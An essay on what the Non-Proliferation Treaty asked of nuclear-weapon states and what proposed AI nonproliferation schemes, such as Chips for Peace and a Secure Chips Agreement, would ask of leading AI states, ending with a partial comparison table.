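# What AI nonproliferation treaty proposals ask of the leading AI states in return

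## What did the Non-Proliferation Treaty ask of the nuclear-weapon states?

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) is the main international agreement against the spread of nuclear arms. It opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, and almost every state has joined it. The five parties it calls nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China) may keep their arsenals for the time being. All other parties promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, and they open their nuclear industries to inspectors.

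Several proposals for a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) would have a few leading states go on building the most capable systems while the rest held back. The NPT is the obvious precedent for what the leading states would owe in return, because states have applied it for more than fifty years and diplomats fought over its wording on this point.

### The bargain, article by article

In Article I of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs, the nuclear-weapon states promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help any other state make or acquire them. In Article II, the other states promise not to receive, make or acquire nuclear weapons, or seek help in making them.

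A state's obligations under the treaty depend on whether it is a nuclear-weapon state, which Article IX defines as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. No state that first tested a device after that date can qualify, so India's 1974 test did not change its status under the treaty.

Article III requires every non-nuclear-weapon state to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in its peaceful activities. Safeguards are the inspections and accounting by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies that nuclear material does not go into weapons. The article does not require the nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards on their own nuclear activities, but it forbids every party, including them, to supply nuclear material or specialised equipment to a non-nuclear-weapon state for peaceful use unless safeguards apply to the material.

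In exchange, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" of all parties to peaceful nuclear energy, and the parties undertake to facilitate the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. In Article V, they also promise to share the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, which some engineers in the 1960s hoped to use to dig canals and harbours. Such explosions proved to have no useful civil applications, and the article has no practical effect today.

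Article VI is the only article about disarmament. Each party undertakes to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on effective measures to end the nuclear arms race "at an early date" and to achieve nuclear disarmament, and on a treaty on general and complete disarmament, which would also cover conventional forces. The obligation applies to all parties, although only those with nuclear weapons have arsenals to give up.

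The treaty bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring nuclear weapons as soon as they join, and inspectors check that they comply, whereas the nuclear-weapon states' duty is to negotiate on disarmament. The majority can't tighten these terms by outvoting the five nuclear-weapon states, because under Article VIII an amendment needs the vote of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

### How the non-aligned states won Article VI

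The United States and the Soviet Union did not originally intend to write a disarmament article. Serious negotiation took place in Geneva from 1965 to 1968, in the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC), which the two superpowers permanently co-chaired. *Unmet Promise* (Duarte, 2018) lists five members from each military alliance, though France left its seat empty, and eight from neither: Brazil, Burma, Ethiopia, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Sweden and the United Arab Republic (now Egypt). These eight could cite a UN General Assembly resolution, adopted by consensus in November 1965, which said the treaty should embody "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers and should be a step towards disarmament.

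On 24 August 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty. Disarmament appeared only in the preamble, which states a treaty's aims without imposing duties. American officials already knew that it would be hard to persuade other states to accept this. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr 2018) reproduces a State Department memorandum from that April about other states' "fear of being frozen indefinitely into second class status". Allies shared this fear. Japan's foreign minister, Takeo Miki, told the Americans in May that the treaty should lead to disarmament "rather than just a weapons freeze".

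Mexico's ambassador, Jorge Castañeda, proposed the first version of Article VI on 19 September. It obliged the nuclear-weapon states alone to negotiate "with all speed and perseverance" on a ban on all nuclear tests, an end to the manufacture of weapons, the liquidation of stockpiles, and the removal of the weapons and their delivery systems from national arsenals. At the same meeting, the American delegate, Adrian Fisher, described his government's plans for a new anti-missile system. Several non-aligned delegations concluded that the nuclear powers meant to go on arming while the treaty restricted everyone else.

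Over the next six months the co-chairs kept the article but removed most of the wording that could have embarrassed them. They first dropped the phrase "all speed", which the American delegation had warned Washington might let other states, at a future review conference, accuse the nuclear powers of failing in their obligations. In February 1968 Sweden's delegate, Alva Myrdal, complained that the obligations had become "considerably weaker". She asked the co-chairs to add "at an early date" and to restore the word "nuclear" before "disarmament", which they had also dropped. The State Department found her amendments moderate and accepted them, mainly to win support from non-aligned states, but the article still set no deadline.

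The list of measures was also dropped. Fisher told allied delegates that the United States could not agree with the Soviet Union on any specific list. India and Sweden had earlier wanted a package deal, in which states would give up nuclear weapons only alongside a test ban, a halt to the production of fissile material and cuts in arsenals. *Disarmament as Politics* (Harries 2015) recounts how the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union replied that insisting on this would make any treaty impossible. Castañeda agreed, saying that to demand specific measures would be "tantamount to opposing the very existence" of a non-proliferation treaty. He called his own article an "imperfect obligation". Sweden dropped its demand, but India kept to it and rejected the treaty.

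Article VI named no specific measures, so there was no standard for judging progress. The American delegation wanted the article to include the word "verification", but the Soviet delegation objected that it might make the non-nuclear states suspicious, when an important purpose of the article was "to make points" with them. The two delegations settled on "effective measures".

Sweden also tried to make a lack of progress on disarmament an explicit ground for leaving the treaty, but the nuclear powers refused. The treaty provided only for a conference to review how it was working, with no power to order a remedy. Myrdal asked what action would follow if a review found the record unsatisfactory, and the final text specifies none.

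The chief Soviet negotiator, Alexei Roshchin, was franker than most about how little the concession required. Fisher would have preferred a stronger preamble, but Roshchin saw no harm in an operative article, since "we will be negotiating here for many years" in any case. Although the governments that made the concession expected to go on doing what they were already doing, the non-aligned states did gain something, because a duty in the body of a treaty carries legal weight that a preamble lacks.

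According to Harries, most governments thought it unjust to divide states into two classes, but they settled for so little because they thought the further spread of nuclear weapons would be much worse and would not risk the treaty over the terms of disarmament. Article VI let them tell their publics that the inequality was temporary. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly commended the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Those abstaining included Brazil, Burma and India, three of the eight non-aligned members of the committee.

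### A duty to negotiate, or to reach agreement?

Lawyers have argued ever since about what Article VI obliges states to do. On the narrow reading, a state complies if it negotiates in good faith, whatever the outcome. Ford's *Interpreting Article VI of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (2007) defends this as the only reading that fits the text and its history, and the history gives it considerable support. In their redraft of October 1967, the Americans numbered the clauses so that no one could read them as a commitment to reach agreement on general disarmament. Even Myrdal conceded that it would "hardly be feasible in legal terms" for states to bind themselves to reach agreements.

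The International Court of Justice (1996) went further when the General Assembly asked it for an advisory opinion on whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons could ever be lawful. The Court could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them when its survival was at stake, and the paragraph recording this passed only on the president's casting vote after a seven–seven split. But the fourteen judges, who included nationals of all five nuclear-weapon states, were unanimous on Article VI, which the Assembly had not asked about. They held that the article goes beyond "a mere obligation of conduct" and obliges states "to achieve a precise result", nuclear disarmament in all its aspects, by negotiating in good faith. States must therefore "bring to a conclusion" the negotiations they pursue.

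Ford calls the Court's remarks legally ill founded and incoherent as a standard for compliance. The second criticism has some force, because no state can conclude a disarmament treaty alone, and a duty to reach a result does not help determine who is at fault when talks collapse. The first is less clear-cut. The Court based its view on the principle of good faith and decades of General Assembly resolutions, and hardly discussed the negotiating record, but that record does not entirely support Ford. Mexico had described the duty as negotiating in good faith "in order to conclude such agreements", in a statement that Canada read back to the ENDC. A state that enters talks intending never to agree breaches the duty on either reading.

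The legal scholar Daniel Joyner treats the treaty as a contract in which disarmament and peaceful nuclear technology rank equally with non-proliferation. A reviewer for the Arms Control Association accused Joyner of using facts selectively. But the reviewer accepted that the nuclear powers' original drafts dealt only with non-proliferation, and that disarmament and peaceful technology were added once the non-nuclear states joined the talks.

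An advisory opinion is not binding, and the one attempt to get a binding judgment failed. In April 2014 the Marshall Islands, the Pacific state where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, sued all nine nuclear-armed states at the Court for failing to negotiate. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, so only those three cases went forward. On 5 October 2016 the Court dismissed all three for lack of jurisdiction, holding that no legal dispute had existed between the Marshall Islands and any of the three governments when the cases were filed. In the British case the judges split eight to eight, and the president cast the deciding vote. The Court did not rule on whether any state had broken the duty to negotiate.

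### The record in warheads

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a count that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. By the start of 2026 the number had fallen 83 per cent, to about 12,187. Defenders of the nuclear-weapon states' record can fairly cite this reduction. But the peak came sixteen years after Article VI took effect, and most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, after the Cold War had ended, so it is hard to tell how much of it, if any, the article caused.

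Russia now has about 5,420 warheads, the United States 5,042, China 620, France 370 and Britain 225. About 510 more belong to India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the treaty, and to North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. Usable stockpiles are growing. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts them at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. All nine nuclear-armed states are modernising their arsenals. The United States is replacing its land-based missiles, its missile submarines and part of its bomber fleet, and Russia is close to finishing the replacement of its Soviet-era strategic forces. China added about 20 warheads in 2025 and has more launchers for intercontinental missiles than either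 Russia or the United States. Britain had planned to reduce its stockpile to 180 warheads, but in 2021 it raised its ceiling to 260.

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026. Kimball (2026) points out in *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* that the two largest arsenals are now under no agreed limits for the first time since 1972, and that no nuclear-armed states are negotiating to limit or reduce their forces. Russia proposed keeping to New START's limits for another year, and the United States proposed talks among several powers on transparency, risk reduction and testing. But Kimball judges that none of the five nuclear-weapon states can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI. That seems right even if the article is read narrowly, as requiring only negotiations.

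### Frontier AI and the same division

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies, not governments, build them by training very large models on vast amounts of data. Training compute is the number of calculations this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). The largest training runs need enormous numbers of specialised chips, which are easier to find and count than skill or ideas. Many treaty proposals therefore set their threshold at an amount of training compute, much as nuclear safeguards track uranium and plutonium.

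The line is looser than the nuclear treaty's. A nuclear test has a date, so the NPT could use it to sort states permanently. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that AI would still improve under a fixed cap on training compute, through better data and algorithms. A state that abstained from large training runs might in a few years be able to build below the cap what only the leaders could build when it signed.

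A frontier state here means one that hosts developers of frontier AI. The United States leads, with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and China comes next. Finke puts China around seven months behind, based on an estimate by Emberson from the same year. By comparison, the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States. Every other country is a non-frontier state, and under a treaty modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty it would promise not to build or acquire AI above an agreed level.

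In return for a promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty offered states a one-sentence commitment to pursue negotiations on disarmament. A similar treaty on AI raises the questions of what the United States, China and frontier AI companies would owe the states that abstained from AI, and whether anyone could tell if they had delivered it.

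## Did the disarmament promise buy other states' restraint?

The case for reciprocal duties usually assumes that other states abstain because the leading states give something back. The NPT is the longest test of this assumption. The nuclear-weapon states made a vague promise on disarmament in 1968 and kept it poorly, yet nearly every other state joined the treaty and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. Either the promise mattered less than diplomats liked to say, or keeping it poorly has done damage that the membership figures don't show.

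The question is hard to answer partly because "restraint" can mean signing the treaty, complying with it, or helping to enforce it. A government might sign because its ally insists and comply because inspectors would catch it cheating, but still refuse to back sanctions against a third country because it resents the nuclear powers for breaking their promise. In that case, the broken promise didn't affect whether the government signed or complied, but the treaty lost some help with enforcement.

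### The linkage argument

Political scientists call the claim that slow disarmament weakens nonproliferation the linkage argument. Kimball made a recent version of it in June 2026, warning that the treaty's foundation is cracking. Knopf's 2012 *International Security* article, *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation*, set out the causal paths that could make the argument true or false.

Under direct linkage, a nuclear power's arsenal or policy prompts another state to build nuclear weapons. Indian elites, for example, often cite China's weapons as a reason why India needed the bomb. Under indirect linkage, states that feel cheated over disarmament stop helping to enforce the treaty, so a would-be proliferator faces fewer obstacles. Many critics see no link between disarmament and proliferation, arguing that states that want the bomb are usually worried about a neighbour. Others fear a reverse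 linkage, in which American disarmament would weaken the guarantees that protect allies and lead some of them to want their own weapons.

Knopf sorted these paths under security, the treaty's institutions and bargaining, norms, domestic politics, and individual psychology. Neither side's logic held in every case, so he inferred that some link probably exists and varies in strength. The inference is sound, but it doesn't establish how large the effect is. In a policy brief on the article, *Bolstering Nonproliferation through Disarmament Progress* (2013), Knopf called the likely benefit of a renewed commitment to disarmament "modest".

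He thought fairness was the strongest reason to expect a link. Since the 1990s the IAEA has asked non-nuclear states to accept the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access. Governments complained that they were taking on new duties while the nuclear powers had not met their old ones. Psychological research suggests that people who feel unfairly treated may withhold cooperation even when doing so hurts them.

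One objection is that American and Russian arsenals shrank enormously after the Cold War without any noticeable rise in support for nonproliferation. Knopf replies that non-nuclear states care less about warhead numbers than about signs that the nuclear powers intend to give the weapons up, such as American ratification of the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. That may be true, but it makes the argument harder to test, because the states making the complaint decide what counts as progress.

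### Why states signed

Verdier (2008), in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, treats the NPT as a purchase. The superpowers buy a state's right to build nuclear weapons, and the state sells if

a ≥ z − c − d

where a is what the superpowers give it, z is the intensity of its rivalry with a neighbour, c is the cost of building the weapons, and d is the penalty for staying outside the treaty. For a country with no serious rival the right-hand side is negative, so it signs for nothing. Verdier's example is Saint Lucia. Offering every state enough to win over the hardest cases would have meant overpaying all the others. The superpowers instead wrote one cheap treaty for everybody, topped it up with private deals, and left out the few states whose price was too high.

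In the 1970s, South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could separate plutonium for a bomb. The United States stopped the sale through a private deal. It threatened to cut off fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction and promised to keep its forces in South Korea.

Verdier then tested the model on whether and when 157 countries ratified the treaty. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised a country's rate of ratification by 71 per cent, while an enduring rivalry with a neighbour lowered it by 41 per cent. A large increase in American aid raised the rate by only about 4 per cent. Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, were slower to ratify than other countries, which Verdier could not readily explain.

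Verdier deliberately left disarmament out of these calculations, noting that the superpowers had never delivered on it. Including it would have been difficult anyway, because the promise in Article VI was the same for every state and so can't explain why Mexico ratified quickly while Argentina waited for decades.

Changes in the ratification rate over time are ambiguous evidence. Between 1977 and 1991, when exporters competed to sell nuclear plants and inspections were weak, states ratified the treaty at about half the rate of the years before and after. Verdier attributes the recovery in the 1990s to renewed cooperation among exporters and tougher inspections. But most of the cuts in nuclear arsenals also came in that decade, so the recovery could also be evidence that disarmament encouraged other states to ratify.

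In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons used archives and interviews to study the question through eleven decisions by Japan, Indonesia, Egypt, Cuba and South Africa about whether to join the treaty, make it permanent in 1995, or accept the Additional Protocol. States with close ties to the American-led order generally agreed after only a diplomatic request. Others needed inducements or personal appeals from the White House, and hostile states faced threats, which often failed. Craig, Amadae and colleagues (2024) debated the book with Gibbons in *Roundtable Review 15-35*.

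In 1995 Indonesia wanted American support for a test ban in return for making the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty permanent. The United States persuaded South Africa not to back this demand, and the non-nuclear states got no legally binding commitments in return for the extension. Gibbons found little evidence in any of the cases that promises to disarm had increased adherence to the treaty.

Her critics disputed how the United States got its way more than they disputed this finding. Nicholas Miller thought much of what Gibbons called diplomacy was coercion, and pointed out that the United States and Canada had implied to Japan that its nuclear supplies depended on ratification. Gibbons largely accepted this. Tom Sauer counted seven of the eleven cases as clearly supporting her thesis and three as American failures. In the remaining case, Cuba's decision to join in 2002, he thinks a need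 for nuclear energy may explain the decision as much as fear of an American attack does. Michal Onderco noted that the archives were mostly American. This is a limitation because American records are better evidence of what the United States asked for than of why Indonesia or Egypt agreed.

Kaplow (2022), in *Membership*, doubts that American pressure explains when states joined. Using case studies of Australia and Switzerland and data on all members, he finds that governments joined when the treaty looked effective, with many members, strong verification and credible enforcement. They did not want to give up the bomb unless others would too. Sweden's prime minister, Tage Erlander, had similarly told the Americans in 1963 that Sweden could build a weapon fairly quickly and did not want to, but that the decision would depend on whether West Germany got one.

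This is reciprocity, but among the states that abstain. Erlander's condition concerned a neighbour's weapons, not the size of the American arsenal. Verdier's figures weakly support this. The worldwide number of ratifications had no clear effect on a state's decision, but states ratified somewhat faster when their neighbours had.

### Why most states kept their word

States that never wanted nuclear weapons had the least reason to refuse the treaty, so a low rate of weapons programmes among members proves little by itself. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, then compared members with non-members that looked equally likely to ratify. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis by the Washington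 think tank CSIS, they estimated that a country had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year outside the treaty and a 1.14 per cent chance inside it.

Six of the thirteen earlier studies had also linked the treaty to less proliferation, while seven had found mixed results or no significant relationship. The new estimate is better than those because it accounts for which states choose to join. It still depends on measuring how much a government wants the bomb, which governments hide, though CSIS notes that the unmeasured factors would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. But Fuhrmann and Lupu measured the effect of membership as a whole, so their comparison can't separate the effect of the Article VI promise from that of the inspections and access to technology that come with it.

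Kaplow's work suggests that reciprocity mattered. Kaplow (2014) defines it as how much one state's payoff depends on whether others comply. In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), he finds that members were more likely to comply after years with few violations than when violations were common, and he traces the same pattern in Japan's repeated reconsideration of the nuclear option. His data cover secret weapons programmes, so they don't show whether the nuclear powers' failure to disarm had a similar effect.

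Allies of a nuclear power could rely on its protection instead of building their own bomb. Gartzke and Kroenig, introducing a 2014 collection of studies, report that Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber found support for the idea that security guarantees reduce the incentive to develop nuclear weapons. But Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, studied West Germany's pursuit of the bomb between 1954 and 1969 and concluded that a protector may also have to threaten to abandon its ally. A single case can't show how often such threats are necessary, but South Korea's experience was similar.

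Guarantees also conflict with disarmament, since the weapons that protect an ally are the ones Article VI is meant to eliminate. Verdier argues that no guarantee would be credible if the guarantor were seriously considering disarming. Knopf's research on security assurances found that allies paid little attention to the size of the American arsenal and judged a guarantee by the quality of their relationship with the United States. Both can be right if Knopf's finding applies to reductions and Verdier's argument applies to near-abolition.

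States outside such alliances have fared worse. Hogklint (2025) examines Ukraine, Libya, North Korea and Iran, and lists the failure to protect states that gave up nuclear arms among the treaty system's main faults. Ukraine surrendered the Soviet warheads on its territory after Russia, the United States and Britain gave it security assurances in 1994, and Russia later invaded it. A government deciding whether to trust a similar promise today would probably give Ukraine's experience more weight than the wording of Article VI.

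### Who helps with enforcement

Scholars used to describe the NPT either as a grand bargain or as a cartel of nuclear powers. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine the two in a game-theoretic model. The United States and the Soviet Union had to collude to coerce some states into compliance, because neither would take on the burden if the other could exploit it. That burden also limited them to coercing only a few states, so most had to find the bargain acceptable and comply voluntarily. Coe and Vaynman support the model with historical documents and a data set of how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules.

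The treaty's origins fit this account. In the early 1960s the United States was planning a nuclear-armed NATO fleet, which the Soviet Union feared would bring West Germany closer to having nuclear weapons. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) recounts how the two governments settled between themselves the question of nuclear sharing from 1964 to 1966, while working towards a nonproliferation treaty.

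The historian Leopoldo Nuti, in *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), objects that Coe and Vaynman neglect the wider Cold War. In his view, the superpowers cooperated because each could by then destroy the other and both wanted to stabilise Europe. If he is right, their collusion depended on conditions that may not recur. Miller, reviewing Gibbons, adds that Washington usually led and Moscow was not an equal partner.

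The model requires most states to comply willingly, but that doesn't mean the promise of disarmament made them willing. Hal Brands, another contributor to the same forum, points to a different incentive, the expectation that the great powers would stop a state's rivals from getting the bomb. A small state could value that service highly even if it never expected the great powers to disarm.

Smaller states also have to decide whether to help punish a violator. Kaplow (2015) argues that they use the violator's other treaty memberships to judge what it wants and whether punishment is likely to work. Resentment over disarmament could also affect this decision indirectly, as Knopf describes, but none of these studies measures how many votes or sanctions states have withheld because of it.

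Gibbons nonetheless recommends that the nuclear powers take disarmament more seriously, and both Miller and Sauer asked how this fits her findings. She answered that the past may be a poor guide because frustration has grown since the Cold War, as the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons shows, and a weaker United States will be less able to overcome it. She expects the members to find it harder to agree on new rules, which is plausible but still a forecast. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, sees a different threat in great-power rivalry, which is eroding the cooperation the system rested on.

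### How much weight reciprocity can bear in an AI treaty

Scholars have not settled why states accept such treaties. Herzog (2025), in *Why States Join Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Treaties*, sorts the explanations into national security, international pressure, global norms, benefits from the treaty itself and domestic politics, and says more research is needed to decide between them. The nuclear record also can't show what fully keeping the disarmament promise would have achieved. The treaty's members agreed on thirteen practical steps towards disarmament in 2000, but Knopf found that progress on some of them was incomplete or nonexistent.

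Still, the evidence suggests that an AI treaty designer seeking signatures should rely first on guarantees, pressure, access to technology, and proof that a state's rivals are abstaining too. A promise of restraint by the leading states would probably win few signatures on its own. Threats work best when suppliers stay united. If the United States and China competed to sell advanced chips and models to abstaining states, as nuclear exporters competed to sell plants after 1977, each would weaken the other's threats.

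Verdier's inequality also suggests that getting states to abstain from AI would become harder over time. Better algorithms reduce the cost of reaching a given level of capability, which lowers c, so the leaders would have to offer more or punish harder each year. Even a country with no military rival could lose a good deal by renouncing useful AI, whereas Saint Lucia lost nothing by renouncing the bomb. An AI treaty would therefore have to rely more on offering access to the technology than the NPT did.

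The leading states' own obligations matter most after the treaty is signed. A limit on training compute would need tightening as algorithms improved, so the leading states would have to keep asking the others for new concessions. The Additional Protocol was such a request, and non-nuclear states responded to it with complaints about the unkept disarmament promise.

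## Which AI proposals keep a tier of frontier states, and what do they ask of it?

Since 2023, several researchers have drafted schemes that would let the leading AI states keep building frontier models while limiting who else could get the means to do so. None of them lists its privileged members or fixes a qualifying date, as the NPT does. The tier exists because a few countries control the supply of the advanced chips needed for frontier training. In 2024, the United States and its democratic allies accounted for more than 90 per cent of the value of the chip supply chain, according to *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024). One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 90 per cent of advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, was the only maker of a machine needed to produce them.

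### Chips and markets in return for regulation

Three of the proposals share a basic design. A state passes laws on frontier AI that meet an international standard, other members or an international body check that it enforces them, and a state that fails the check loses access to chips or markets.

The earliest proposal, *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), calls for an International AI Organization that would certify jurisdictions, meaning a country's laws and regulators. Those regulators would then certify companies. The proposal is modeled on civil aviation, where the United States can ban a country's airlines if that country's safety oversight falls short of international rules. Certified states would likewise refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could also refuse to sell chips to those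 jurisdictions.

To earn its certificate, a state would have to license the training of large models, the firms that train them and the data centres they use. Trager and colleagues suggested thresholds of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for models and 1,000 specialised chips for data centres. A year later, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken about 20 times as much compute as that model threshold, and treated 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the emerging standard.

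The scheme's most original feature is that it could make punishment automatic, because a state might have to write the trade bans into its own law before it could get a certificate. Normally, states have to find the political will to punish a violator, and each would rather leave the job to someone else. Members of existing export-control groups also agree not to sell what another member has refused to sell. This would stop suppliers from undercutting each other, as nuclear exporters did after 1977. But if one or two large markets left the scheme, others might follow.

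As evidence that certification works, Trager and colleagues cite the Financial Action Task Force, which assesses countries' rules against money laundering. Compliance with its recommendations rose from 36 per cent of countries in 2012 to 76 per cent in 2022. This increase shows that governments will change their laws to keep access to markets. It is weaker evidence that the new laws reduce money laundering, because nobody can measure money laundering well.

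O'Keefe, a lawyer who had worked at OpenAI, named Chips for Peace after "Atoms for Peace", the 1953 speech in which President Eisenhower offered to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home to prevent catastrophes, sharing its benefits with states that would otherwise miss out, and stopping non-members from undercutting the first two commitments, mainly by denying them chips and cloud computing.

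Belfield, at the University of Cambridge, proposed two institutions. An International AI Agency would set standards, monitor compliance and promote access to AI, much as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A Secure Chips Agreement would copy the export rule in Article III of the NPT. Its members would sell large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that complied with the agency's safeguards. The restriction would cover fewer than one in 400,000 chips. Belfield expects it to be effective because chips go out of date within a few years, so a state could not rely on a stockpile.

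All three proposals are cautious about letting outsiders into frontier laboratories. Under the certification scheme, a state's own regulators would inspect its companies, and international staff would do so only at that state's request. Trager and colleagues think international inspections of the most advanced firms would probably spread their technical secrets. They also point out that IAEA inspections under the NPT check only the declarations of non-nuclear-weapon states.

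O'Keefe suggests that Chips for Peace could use tools such as inspections by international experts, reviews by fellow members and intelligence-gathering by the most powerful members. He considers direct international regulation of AI companies "out of reach" for now, because governments guard their control of the industry. Belfield's proposed agency would start by checking companies' conduct against their published safety policies. It might later use cryptographic methods to monitor chips remotely, and visits to data centres are a distant goal. He notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its model for inspections.

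Chips for Peace is the most explicit about what other states would receive. The states that gain most from frontier AI "would be obligated to contribute" to programmes for the rest. These might offer subsidised use of models, help in adapting them to local needs, computing capacity, training or cash, though O'Keefe gives no amounts. He wants the recipients to lead in deciding what they need. He warns that a state might accept chips or model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and then leave the agreement. The other two proposals make an international body responsible for spreading benefits but don't oblige any particular state to supply them.

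The duties might also not cover military AI. Trager and colleagues deal only with civilian AI, which excludes systems that a state builds under its direct authority for its armed forces or intelligence services. A frontier state could therefore avoid certification by moving its most advanced work into a military programme. O'Keefe concedes that governments may find it harder to regulate their own projects than private ones, and may be lenient with companies they see as national champions.

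### What became of the early proposals

No government has adopted any of the three. Trager and colleagues wanted a summit to set a timetable for their organisation, with agreement on its structure within six months. Governments held AI summits at Bletchley Park in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and Paris in 2025, but did not create the organisation. Belfield hoped his agency would grow out of those summits and a network of AI safety institutes (government bodies that test models) that ten countries and the European Union had agreed to form.

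The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the nearest thing to a worldwide system for chips. It sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips, but the Trump administration withdrew it that May, before most of it took effect. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that the replacement should still sort countries into tiers, and that Washington should use chips as leverage in deals with "geopolitical swing states". Two months later CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended further data-centre partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

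These deals resemble the private bargains that supplemented the NPT, such as the American promise to keep troops in South Korea. The AI deals give the buyer chips, and sometimes a data centre, but all the conditions CNAS describes apply to the buyer. A Gulf state that signed one would gain no right to ask how an American laboratory tests its models.

The Secure Chips Agreement is now discussed mainly in research. Belfield's paper is dated September 2024 but appeared online in July 2025, after the US had dropped the Diffusion Rule. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a study of which controls built into chips would suit which kind of regulation, cites the agreement as an example of a treaty with its own verification body.

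### Controls aimed at terrorists

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the best-known strategy of 2025, does not propose a nonproliferation treaty. It expects the superpowers to restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one of them dominance. Its separate nonproliferation measures target what it calls rogue actors, meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states.

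The first measure is to track advanced chips the way governments track enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that named the buyer, officials would visit data centres to check that the chips were still there, and chips might switch themselves off if someone moved them to the wrong country. AI companies would also have to guard their model weights well enough to defeat well-funded terrorists. Hendrycks and colleagues do not ask for security that could keep out a rival superpower, because they think building it would take years and drive away the Chinese researchers American companies depend on.

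They also want governments to test whether a model's safeguards stop people from using it to make weapons. They prefer legal liability to licensing because good practice changes too fast for regulators to prescribe it.

These measures would restrict the leading states' companies, but each government would adopt them out of its own fear of terrorists, not as an obligation to other states. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States treated chips like nuclear material, China might do the same. They come closest to proposing a reciprocal duty when they suggest an international ban on releasing the weights of models with the skills of an expert virologist. The ban would mainly restrict the developers able to build such models.

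They reject a voluntary moratorium on the grounds that armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and that no one could verify it. In their conclusion, they imagine a later period of good relations in which several states supervise a slow advance to superintelligence and negotiate how to share the benefits, but they don't ask any state to commit to this now.

*Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, *Arms Control Today*, 2026) describes the "Asilomar process" and proposes neither a treaty nor a tier of frontier states. The process began in April 2026, when more than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities, think tanks and US national laboratories met in California to discuss nuclear and biological dangers. *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026) sets out the seven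 principles that followed. Among other things, they require AI developers to help anticipate risks, humans to control the use of nuclear weapons, and the whole world to have a role in governing AI.

Although the principles use the word "must", they are not binding. Shaw and colleagues chose an informal process because they doubt that existing treaties can move quickly enough. At the NPT's 2026 review conference, negotiators deleted every reference to AI from the draft final document and still failed to agree on the rest. Several AI companies and governments have endorsed the Asilomar process, and a second conference is due in April 2027.

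### Six possible duties compared

The table shows what each proposal asks of frontier states. "Binding" means a state would have to accept the duty to join the scheme or stay in it. "Voluntary" means the text recommends the measure or offers it as an option. "Inspection at home" means monitoring by outsiders inside a state's own laboratories or data centres. The entries for *Superintelligence Strategy* cover only the part on nonproliferation.

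| Proposal | Safety standards | Inspection at home | Pace limits | Benefit delivery | Shared decisions | Eventual surrender of national control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification (2023) | Binding | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Binding | Absent |
| Chips for Peace (2024) | Binding | Voluntary | Absent | Binding | Voluntary | Absent |
| Secure Chips Agreement and International AI Agency (2024) | Binding | Voluntary | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary | Absent |
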